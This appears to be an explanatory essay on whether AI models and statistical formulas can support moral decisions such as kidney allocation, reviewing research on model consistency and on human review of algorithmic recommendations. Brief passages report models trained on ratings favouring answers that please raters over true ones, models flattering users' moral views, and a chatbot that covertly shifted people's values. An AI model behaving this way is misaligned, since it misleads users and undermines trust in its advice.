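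The hospital has to decide which of these influences it wants. A transplant committee should not favour its members' relatives, even though it is natural for a parent to do so. It is harder to decide whether vivid suffering should influence the ranking. If Mrs Osei's daughter writes a moving letter and Mr Hale has no one to write for him, a model that reads both files might favour Mrs Osei although both patients are equally ill. The hospital could test this by adding such a letter to one file, then to the other, and comparing the rankings. Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could make models more or less sensitive to context by altering their internal activity while they ran. This might help a hospital that knew which influences it wanted to reduce.

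In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven models rate how acceptable acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. The acts came from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the study concentrated on 4,678 cases that people were likely to disagree about. Saim and Jiang added emotions to the descriptions without stating a cause. For example, one version read "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and in another the buyer felt remorse.

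Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, rose by 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings from GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Ratings from Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model of about the same age, fell slightly in both conditions.

Saim and Jiang also tested whether adding an emotion could make a model confuse reasonable and unreasonable claims. They used sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two not. For example, someone might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. They then added the same emotion to all four claims. With a negative emotion, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the sets. This result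 is the source of the widely quoted finding that emotion reverses up to 20% of moral verdicts. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash reversed 3% or 4% of the sets, depending on the emotion. Model size does not fully explain the difference, because Qwen-3-30B did as well as those two, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reversed 7%.

Even 3% would matter to a hospital, because the right order in these sets is meant to be clear. But some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between ratings. The hospital could check by having its model rate the unaltered claims twice and counting how often the order changed.

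Saim and Jiang report that people do not show the same pattern, but they asked only four people, who each rated 100 situations. With a negative emotion, one person's average rating fell by about a quarter of a point and another's rose by 0.85. Four people are too few, and these four disagree too much, to show how people in general respond. An emotion can also be relevant to a moral judgement. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is unpleasant, and many people would think better of someone who regrets what he is doing.

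### The motives behind a verdict

A model could reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons, and then disagree with them in a new kind of case. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) describes a test for this, using a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing. In different versions he keeps quiet, tells the hospital, tells a regulator or tells a newspaper. Two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742, had already rated the doctor's character and motives on scales from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models from 2024 and 2025, and told them to answer as people of various ages and backgrounds.

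In the comparison with the smaller group, the models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated highly with people's, at between .90 and .95, but a correlation of four pairs of numbers is weak evidence. Even .95 barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correlation also ignores how large the differences between versions are. Llama-3.1-8B scored .92 although it rated the doctor who went to the newspaper almost the same as the doctor who kept quiet, at 4.08 and 4.09.

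The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud in any way instead of keeping quiet, again in the comparison with the smaller group.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
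| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and all the models rated the doctor who reported the fraud more favourably. People saw him as more dutiful but no more eager to help others, and rather more hostile towards his colleague. Every model, however, rated him as more eager to help. People who saw him as hostile also tended to think less of his character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models.

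This suggests that if a nurse reported a colleague out of spite, and the file made the spite plain, a model might judge the nurse more kindly than people would. The hospital could check this prediction. Wu and Dreher did not test such a case, and they stress that their results do not show how people or models reach a verdict. People and models gave the motive and character ratings together, so nobody knows whether one rating influenced the other.

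The results also don't show that the models were wrong. Perhaps people are too suspicious of whistleblowers, and a doctor who risks his job to expose fraud usually does want to help. A hospital trying to predict how staff will react to a report should worry that the models' answers differ from people's, but it might prefer the models' answers when it wants to treat the whistleblower fairly.

The same experiment gives a reason not to use a model as a stand-in for a varied panel of people. The two groups of people heard the story in slightly different ways, and the larger group rated the doctor's sense of duty 0.34 points lower. When Wu and Dreher gave the models the story as each group heard it, along with that group's mix of ages and backgrounds, the models' ratings differed by less than 0.1. Researchers had also recruited the two groups differently, so the cause of the human difference is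 unknown. Still, telling a model to answer as a retired widow or a student changed its ratings very little.

The hospital could change one fact at a time, such as whether a patient's family is pressuring him, and check whether the ranking changes when it should. It would learn more this way than by asking the model for its reasons. Wu and Dreher cite research showing that a model's explanation may not match the information that shaped its answer, and the same was true of the explanations Haidt's participants gave for their judgements.

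### Ratings from readers

Another approach is to have people rate a model's answers. Wu and Dreher mention research in which people perceived models' moral advice as highly virtuous. Such ratings are relevant to whether patients will accept a decision, but they are much weaker evidence that it is correct.

Even Delphi's score of 92.8% is based on ratings. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a match with crowdworkers' labels, but the chart that presents it uses crowdworkers' ratings of 1,000 of the program's answers. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. People may find several answers to the same question plausible. For example, someone who would have called an act rude might also accept "it's bad" or even "it's understandable".

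The difficulty grows when the answers are long and well written. Suppose the hospital asks patients to rate two explanations of why Mr Hale should come first, one by the nurse and one by a language model. The nurse's is three hurried sentences, while the model's acknowledges how painful the wait has been for both families and sets out the reasons in order. Patients would probably prefer the model's, and they might be right to value a clear and kind explanation. But the model could have written an equally clear and kind explanation for putting Mrs Osei first, so the ratings wouldn't show whether it had chosen the right patient.

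The hospital could test whether patients are judging the decision or the prose by having the model defend choosing the wrong patient in some clear cases, such as one where the patient at the top of the list has refused the operation. If patients rate these explanations nearly as highly as the others, they are rating the prose. Much lower ratings would show that they are at least paying attention to the decision, but not that they could spot a subtler mistake.

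Ratings can also mislead during training. Companies commonly train language models to give the answers that human raters prefer, which makes the models more useful and usually more polite. Oh and Demberg note that this training has also led models to favour answers that appeal to the raters over true ones. This is Greene's problem of the bad trainer again. A model trained on ratings may score well on them without being right more often.

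### Disputes about how to test

Researchers disagree about whether a moral test can have an answer key. Talat and colleagues deny that morality is a test to be passed, and would rather have engineers add specific safeguards, as car makers add seat belts, than build machines that give moral verdicts. Jiang and colleagues reply that regulation and human supervision cannot keep up with the speed and scale of modern AI systems, so the systems themselves need some sense of people's values. A hospital is in an easier position than either side imagines, because it needs a key only for its own decisions. It can build one from its written policies and from clear cases that its committee has discussed, leaving out cases that divide the committee.

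Researchers also disagree about what a change of verdict means. Oh and Demberg treat changes as failures, which is fair when only the labels differ. Sauter and Schirmer follow Haas and colleagues (2026), who want tests to cover the range of moral and non-moral factors that affect a decision. On that approach, a model can fail by keeping the same verdict when a relevant factor changes. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which facts should matter, and a transplant unit cannot use a benchmark to make that moral decision.

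Tests that force a model to choose can also miss useful refusals. Oh and Demberg's dilemmas required one of two answers, and they discarded replies such as "I cannot choose between the two cases". They left one model, Llama-2-13B, out of their results because it nearly always replied this way. Yet they also say that models should ideally decline dilemmas they cannot handle. In a hospital, refusals are useful if they send cases to a person and occur mostly in cases the model would have got wrong. The hospital should therefore count right verdicts, wrong verdicts and refusals separately. A model that refuses 10% of cases and gets 2% wrong may be safer than one that never refuses and gets 5% wrong.

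Averaging over many formats, as Sauter and Schirmer did, gives a better estimate of a model's underlying tendency, just as asking the nurse on several days would. But it hides how much the answers vary, which matters to a doctor who asks only once. If the hospital tests a model by averaging 60 answers, it should also average 60 answers when it uses the model.

None of these methods solves the problem that people may judge a written description differently from the situation itself. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Even if a model judges written cases as well as the nurse does, it may have less information than a nurse at the bedside. To compare them fairly, the hospital would have to give the model its usual files, let the nurse see her patients as usual, and have a panel with access to both the files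 and the patients decide who was right.

Models change quickly, so published results soon describe outdated products. Even GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash date from 2025. Saim and Jiang found that the most capable models were among the steadiest, which gives some reason to expect newer ones to be steadier. But the hospital should rerun its tests on the exact version it plans to use, and again after every update.

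### Where the errors fall

A single accuracy figure can obscure poor performance in the cases where review matters most. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 past decisions that a panel has studied at length. The model agrees with the panel in 98% of the 950 routine cases, but in only 60% of the 50 unusual ones, such as a patient who may be hiding his reluctance or a family with two members on the list. Its overall agreement is still about 96%.

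| Cases | Number | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 98% | 19 |
| Unusual | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 96.1% | 39 |

The overall agreement rate is 96.1%, but more than half of the disagreements come from just 5% of the cases. On those cases, the model does only somewhat better than a coin toss.

The overall figure could also lead the hospital to the wrong decision about the nurse. Assume that the panel is right, and that she again feels uneasy at 60% of wrong rankings and 20% of right ones. Swapping the patients whenever she is uneasy reduces errors only if the model gets more than a quarter of its rankings wrong. It gets 3.9% wrong overall, and following her unease in all cases would raise the number of errors from 39 to about 208, so the hospital might conclude that she should never intervene. But the model is wrong in 40% of the unusual cases. If she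 intervened only in those, she would correct 12 rankings and spoil 6, reducing total errors from 39 to 33. She might well notice a different share of the errors among unusual patients, which is a reason to test her on them too.

Fifty cases are too few to measure the model's weakness precisely. With 60% agreement on 50 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. To narrow that range to five points either way, the hospital would need about 370 unusual cases. If it drew cases at random, it would have to study about 7,400 to find that many, so it would do better to seek out unusual cases or write them.

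Choosing between models by their overall score can likewise favour the one that does worse on unusual cases. Jiang and colleagues built a second version of Delphi that breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on them, adds verdicts from written rules such as "do not kill", and settles on the answer that conflicts least with the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on strongly charged queries that had caused errors in the original, but fell by 2.0 points on ordinary examples. If the same changes applied to the hospital's 1,000 cases, the second version would get 19 more routine cases wrong and about 2 more unusual ones right. Its overall score would drop from 96.1% to about 94.4%, so a hospital that looked only at that score would reject it.

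## Building a procedure from human judgements

The hospital could also build its own procedure from the verdicts of its nurses and surgeons. Psychologists have found that a copy of someone's judgement is often better than the original.

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in the whole group. If only 5% of a group of prisoners will turn violent, a psychologist who expects violence from a third of them must be wrong about most of that third.

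A formula of this kind usually gets its weights from records of what happened later, and a hospital has no such records for fairness. Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study is closer to the hospital's situation because he derived his formulas from the judges' own decisions. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Each profile had scores on 11 scales, and each patient had an independent diagnosis. Goldberg used regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of answers, to estimate how much each scale counted in each clinician's judgements. The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they imitated. In 2008 Karelaia and Hogarth pooled many similar studies and found strong support for this effect.

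Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that random variation makes people's judgements much less accurate. A clinician who gives a scale too much weight on Monday and too little on Tuesday makes errors on both days, whereas the formula uses her average weight every time.

Suppose again that the stable part of the nurse's ratings correlates with the correct answers at .70, and a single rating at .57. A formula that reproduced the stable part exactly would also correlate at .70. A real formula would do worse, because it would miss whatever she notices that isn't on the form. It would still be more accurate than her single ratings if missing that information lowered the correlation by less than her random errors do.

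### Errors that consistency preserves

Goldberg could check his formulas against the diagnoses, so he knew they were more accurate. A hospital that made a formula from the nurse's rankings would know only that the formula was more consistent than she is.

The formula could also make a bias worse. Suppose 100 pairs of patients have equally strong claims, and in each pair one patient has a family and the other lives alone. The nurse slightly favours families but is inconsistent, so she gives the kidney to the patient with a family 60 times and to the patient who lives alone 40 times. A formula that always makes the choice she is more likely to make would give all 100 kidneys to patients with families. The hospital could have the formula choose at random when a pair is close, but it would first have to decide that close pairs are ties rather than hard cases with a right answer.

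Averaging several judgements has a similar benefit and a similar limit. Take the test-retest correlation of .66 from the sacrifice dilemmas, and suppose the nurse's ratings were equally stable. If the variance of a single rating is 1, the stable part accounts for .66 of it and random error for .34. When she rates the same case three times independently and takes the mean, the stable part is unchanged but the error variance falls to a third, or about .113. The stable share is then

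.66 ÷ (.66 + .113) ≈ .85

Statisticians call this share the reliability coefficient. It measures consistency, not how often someone is right. The last column of the table again assumes a correlation of .70 between the stable part and the correct answers.

| Independent ratings averaged | Reliability coefficient | Highest possible correlation with the correct answers | Correlation if the stable part is at .70 |
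|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .66 | .81 | .57 |
| 3 | .85 | .92 | .65 |
| 10 | .95 | .98 | .68 |

The last figure never rises above .70, however many ratings she averages, because averaging doesn't remove her lasting biases. Averaging the ratings of three different nurses would reduce the effect of one nurse's fondness for Mrs Osei, but not the effect of an attitude the whole ward shares.

### A model for a surgeon at 3 a.m.

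There is often no time to collect three ratings. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. because a car crash had killed a kidney donor. He had a few minutes to choose the recipient and no time to read the charts. He was groggy and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a six-step process for building a model in advance to help such a surgeon.

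1. Collect features. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the list. They merge duplicates, clarify vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants.
3. Elicit choices. Participants choose between two patients when some features favour one and some favour the other.
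4. Fit a model to each person's choices, and test how well it predicts choices it has not learned from.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.
6. Compare the model's output with the person's verdict in a real case.

The first two steps give the computer a short list of features that people recognise as reasons. It therefore needs far less data than a network that learns from free descriptions, and its output is easier to explain to a patient. In early surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, religion, wealth and political beliefs should not matter. Almost all thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should matter. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of people who depend on the patient.

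Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask for choices in the third step because people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. Their website also let participants flip a coin instead of choosing, which helps show what differences they consider too small to matter.

The fifth step, the most ambitious, is to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias. To correct for ignorance, researchers would vary how much information participants get, measure how their choices change, and predict what each person would choose if fully informed. The idea comes from Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To detect confusion, researchers would describe patients using three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the detail may have overwhelmed her, or she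 may have had a good reason to treat the fuller cases differently. To reduce bias, researchers would hide race and similar facts, then check whether other facts, such as a postcode, were standing in for race by comparing the chances of black and white patients who were otherwise alike.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections, so this step was largely a plan. It also requires moral decisions. If participants learn that a patient's drinking caused his kidney disease and then favour him less, researchers might disagree about whether the participants are better informed or prejudiced. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose applying only standards that the participants themselves accept. This works well for race, where nearly everyone agrees, but offers little help with criminal records.

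In the sixth step, the surgeon decides that patient A should get the kidney, then runs a model trained on hundreds of his earlier choices. If the model's output matches his decision, he can be more confident. If it differs, he has a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. A match is good evidence that tiredness hasn't led him to make a mistake, but much weaker evidence that his choice is fair, since the model would also have any lasting bias in his earlier choices that the corrections missed.

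### What the model may miss

The procedure depends on the fourth step, in which a formula has to capture how a person weighs one patient against another. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Many earlier models used a weighted sum, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. The participants' explanations often did not fit that form.

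Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. One saw a great difference between a patient with no dependents and a patient with one, but none between one and two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A weighted sum can't represent this judgement, because it adds as much for the second dependent as for the first. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some features mattered only in combination. For example, one participant gave weight to a patient's children only if they were young.

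Four participants changed their minds during the interview. When they had to give reasons, two revised their views on whether dependents should count. Another had said a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. A model fitted to the choices these people made before the interview would have preserved views they no longer held. Most reversals in the sacrifice dilemmas looked like random variation, so a hospital would want to know whether a changed answer came from reconsideration or chance. It could discuss each participant's reasons first and collect the choices afterwards.

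These are people's own accounts of how they decide, which may be mistaken. A better test is whether a model that allows for thresholds predicts choices more accurately. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built one with two stages. The first stage converts each feature into points and can, for example, give the same points for one dependent as for three. It can also let one feature change how another counts. The second stage adds up each patient's points and turns the difference into a probability:

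chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(points for A − points for B))

Equal points give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. An ordinary weighted sum can convert points to chances in the same way, but it can only calculate the points by multiplying each feature by a fixed number and adding the results.

Cousins and colleagues used the repeated kidney choices that Boerstler's team had collected, with 15 participants from one study and 40 from the other. They fitted both models separately for each person, using 70% of that person's choices, and tested them on the rest. The weighted sum predicted 90% of the remaining choices in the first study and 89% in the second. The two-stage model predicted 90% in both. Some of the choices the models missed are probably impossible for any model to predict, because people sometimes change their answer when they see the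 same pair again.

Thresholds and combinations therefore made almost no difference to how well the models predicted these choices, but they made more difference to the explanation. For one participant, the two-stage model was right 78% of the time and the weighted sum 76%. Unlike the weighted sum, the two-stage model showed that extra years of life mattered to this person only when a patient had no dependents. When Cousins and colleagues simulated decision-makers who followed such rules by design, the two-stage model was right 89% of the time and the weighted sum 85%. The gap may be smaller for real people because they follow the rules less strictly than they say, or because a weighted sum approximates the rules well on ordinary patients.

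The approximation could fail badly on an unusual patient. A weighted sum gives a man with six children six times the credit it gives a man with one, while someone who considers only whether a patient has children gives both men the same credit. An average accuracy of 90% would hardly reflect this error because few patients have six children.

Participants in these experiments also saw only the four or five features that the model received, so the 90% does not show how well a model would predict the choices of a nurse who knows the patients.

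### Deciding, flagging or asking

A hospital with such a model could let it choose the recipient, use it to flag disagreements with the surgeon, or have software present questions and facts without recommending anyone. Suppose the surgeon makes 1,000 night-time choices between two patients, and 150 of them differ from what he would decide when rested. The model differs from his rested judgement in 100 of the 1,000, and the two sets of errors are independent.

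The surgeon and the model will disagree in 220 cases. The surgeon is wrong in 135 of these, and the model is wrong in the other 85. In 15 further cases both are wrong, so they agree and nobody reviews the decision.

| Arrangement | Choices that differ from the surgeon's rested judgement |
|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 150 |
| Model alone | 100 |
| Flagging, if the second look is always right | 15 |
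| Flagging, if the second look is a coin toss | 125 |

Flagging disagreements for a second look is better than letting the model decide only if the reviewer is right in more than about 61% of the flagged cases, which is how often the model is right when it and the surgeon disagree. A rested colleague with the charts might easily manage that, but the same tired surgeon with three minutes left might not. The surgeon and the model are also likely to find the same cases hard, so in practice they would probably share more than 15 errors.

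The table measures every arrangement against the surgeon's rested judgement. If he undervalues patients who live alone even when rested, an arrangement could score perfectly and still be unfair to them.

Software that asks the surgeon questions doesn't need the right moral weights. It might ask whether anyone has spoken to Mr Hale without his family present, or point out that Mrs Osei joined the waiting list late because she could not get an early diagnosis. A good question can bring out something that was never on the form, which a model fitted to the form cannot do. But whoever writes the questions influences what the surgeon thinks about, and a long list would be useless at 3 a.m. The surgeon also has to weigh the answers himself, so his tiredness still affects the choice.

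Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously with significant human oversight. One liked the idea that the computer could "do the cold math" so that he or she would not have to feel guilty. That would spare a surgeon some distress, but it might also make the surgeon less likely to question the result.

### Advisers that start from the user's values

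Philosophers have proposed software advisers for moral decisions of every kind. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) discusses a design by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. The user enters her principles, and the software gathers facts about her situation and works out what those principles require. It has no emotions, favours nobody unless instructed to, and gives the same advice whenever the principles and circumstances are the same. Experts set some limits in advance so that it never recommends killing or stealing.

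Giubilini and Savulescu hope the advice will also make people think. Someone who wants to be more altruistic might learn that her principles require her to give away most of her spare income. She would then have to change either her behaviour or her principles, much as in reflective equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues object that people don't have a fixed set of values to enter. People work out what they value partly in response to each situation, and there is no bias-free moment when they can report their true principles. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as useful, while the designers see it as a fault to correct. The kidney experiments support the objection only in part. People chose consistently in the easy pairs but wavered on the hard ones, where they would most want advice. Liu and colleagues still think an adviser limited to one area may be feasible.

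An adviser that starts from the user's principles may also do little more than repeat them. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, call this the risk of an echo chamber. If a surgeon believes that patients who drank deserve no help, the software will consistently advise him to pass them over. The designers could forbid that principle, but they would then be making a moral judgement that the design was meant to leave to the user.

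Lara and Deckers instead proposed a "Socratic" assistant, which would discuss the user's reasons with her and leave the conclusion to her. They worried that a user of the other kind of adviser decides only whether to follow the advice, and so gets no practice in moral thinking. Liu and colleagues reply that she can still reject the advice or seek a second opinion, but they agree that people might lose skill if they stop deliberating.

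Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider the danger of losing skill in moral judgement overblown and outweighed by the mistakes a model could prevent. They compare a moral model to satellite navigation, which drivers often rightly follow against their instincts. But a surgeon never gets confirmation that an allocation was fair, whereas a driver soon finds out whether the device took her to the right street. These arguments are predictions, not measurements. A hospital could measure any loss of skill by having its staff judge a sample of cases without the model each year and checking whether they had become less consistent. It will also need fresh human judgements whenever it updates the model, which is another reason to do this.

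The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody should follow a machine's moral advice, however good it is. He says moral advice deserves to be followed only when it comes from someone with moral authority, which requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. People recognise these qualities through facial expression, body language and tone of voice, which machines lack. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, an essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, replies that readers often judge an author wise from a book alone. It also gives the hypothetical example of Henry, a shy man with a stutter who judges Christian moral questions superbly but has no authority in his community. His family follow his advice and seem right to do so.

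On this view, the test is whether the adviser judges better than the person who asks. That seems the right standard for a hospital, but applying it requires evidence that the adviser does. Henry's family have watched him for years and share his Christian standards, while the surgeons on a transplant committee may disagree about what fairness requires.

### Language models as moral advisers

Language models already give moral advice to anyone who asks. Unlike the surgeon's model, they have values that a company chose. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote the document it calls Claude's constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list and wanted to teach it how to think. The new document goes beyond ordinary moral standards on honesty, asking for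 substantially more of it than many accounts of ethics do.

In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the writer Zvi thinks that combining everyone's intuitions would give a model's ethics a much better basis than most alternatives. But he thinks developers will have to do better, because common intuition goes badly wrong on questions of scale, economics and long-term strategy. Allocating kidneys is partly a question of scale, since a rule that seems kind to one patient can make several others lose their place. A developer can write a principle to correct such an intuition, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would correct a surgeon's choices, but somebody still has to decide that the intuition is mistaken.

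Galatolo and colleagues tested whether language models can supply the reasoning that a Socratic assistant would need. In one task, a model had to turn an abstract value into a rule for a particular situation, such as what loyalty requires of a doctor whose dying patient asks for help to end his life. In the other, it had to work out whether an action satisfied or broke such a rule. The models assessed arguments that people had already rated and also wrote their own.

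The best combined score was 62 out of 100. The models generally did worse at deriving rules than at applying them. When they judged whether an argument about applying a rule was correct, the best agreed with the human raters about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some scored far higher, up to 98%, when writing their own arguments. But another program graded those arguments, and it had matched the human ratings only 75% of the time in its own test, so its mistakes may partly explain the high scores. Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed commercial models and models that work through a problem at length before answering, so we can infer little from their results about the systems that a hospital could buy in late 2026.

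An adviser can also change what its user values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The experimenters had told the chatbot to push people towards a stricter or more lenient view on four scenarios, and people discussed four others with a neutral version. Judgements moved in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift was 1.0 to 2.1. The neutral conversations produced no change. Participants did not realise that the persuasive chatbot was trying to influence them, and they found both versions equally likable and convincing.

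The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when it is set up to persuade, but not how ordinary advice affects people. It still matters to a hospital that wants to build a model from its surgeons' choices. If the surgeons have spent months discussing cases with a chatbot that leans one way, their new choices may partly reflect the chatbot, and a model fitted to those choices would look like independent support for the chatbot's advice.

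The opposite fault is flattery. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which language models tended to affirm a user's view instead of questioning it, and other research in which some users trusted a model's moral advice at least as much as a person's. A surgeon who says he is inclined to choose Mrs Osei and asks whether that seems fair may get a warm, well-argued yes. He would get a more useful answer if he described both patients in neutral terms without saying which he preferred.

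## Keeping a person in the decision and checking that review works

Whatever procedure the hospital uses, it still has to decide whether a nurse or a surgeon may change the result. If the aim is to make fewer mistakes, the reviewer has to correct more verdicts than she makes wrong, which is also the test for swapping patients whenever the nurse feels uneasy. She meets it when *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that she corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct verdicts that she wrongly changes.

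A reviewer can raise the error rate even if she corrects most of the machine's errors and rarely changes a correct ranking. Suppose the machine gets 5% of rankings wrong, and she corrects 60% of those but wrongly changes 4% of the correct ones. In 1,000 rankings, she corrects 30 of the 50 errors and spoils 38 of the 950 correct rankings, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.8%. She adds more errors than she removes because correct rankings outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

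As the machine gets more accurate, a reviewer can change fewer of its correct verdicts before she adds more errors than she removes. The table assumes that she always corrects 60% of the machine's errors.

| Machine's error rate | Share of correct verdicts she can change before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

In practice she may also catch a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer, because it is hard to stay alert for something that happens once in 100 cases.

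When there are only two patients to choose between, the condition is simply that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be right. The reviewer in the example made 68 changes, and only 30 of them (44%) were right. So the hospital needs to know her accuracy only on the cases where she overrides the machine.

These sums count all errors equally. The hospital might accept eight more mistakes in choosing between patients with nearly equal claims if the reviewer also stopped it from giving a kidney to someone who had refused one. It could count a grave error as, say, ten ordinary ones, but someone would have to choose that number.

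### How a less accurate reviewer can help

A nurse who is wrong more often than the machine can still improve its results if she notices something that is missing from its data. Suppose that she would get 150 of the 1,000 rankings wrong on her own, and the machine gets 50 wrong. Suppose also that 30 of the machine's errors involve patients who, like Mr Hale, are hiding that they do not want the operation, which the form has no place to record. The nurse spots 24 of these, but in five other cases she mistakes ordinary nerves for reluctance and changes a correct ranking.

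| Arrangement | Wrong rankings in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 150 |
| Machine alone | 50 |
| Nurse changes every ranking she disagrees with | 150 |
| Nurse changes a ranking only when she thinks a patient is reluctant | 31 |

The reviewer helps as long as she sticks to information the machine lacks. If she also corrects its predictions of how long each patient will live, she reintroduces her own errors. This holds even if moral judgement can be codified, provided the form in use has no question about reluctance.

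### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from courts. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, an algorithm predicts each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommends release or detention before trial, but a judge makes the final decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether the judges' overrides made these decisions more accurate.

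A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the courts assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

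On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with much the same recorded characteristics. Angelova and colleagues think the better judges made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more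 likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

The evidence about why the judges differed is only suggestive, but it fits both sides of the argument about intuition. A few people seem to notice something useful that a machine misses, while most who believe they are doing so add mistakes. The hospital could not use seniority to tell the two groups apart, because the good and bad judges had similar years of experience. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill make this less surprising, since a judge never finds out how the people she detained would have behaved.

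Angelova and colleagues also cite research from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse staff. Many doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight is right everywhere, because the effect of oversight depends on who does it.

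### Reviewers who follow the machine

A reviewer can also fail by deferring. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Among marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She thinks recommendations may work partly by changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation may be easier to defend than one who ignored it.

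In June 2017, the risk assessment tool used by officers who decide whether to detain immigrants stopped recommending release. Two layers of human review did little to offset this major change. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and that supervisors counteracted even this small change by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people.

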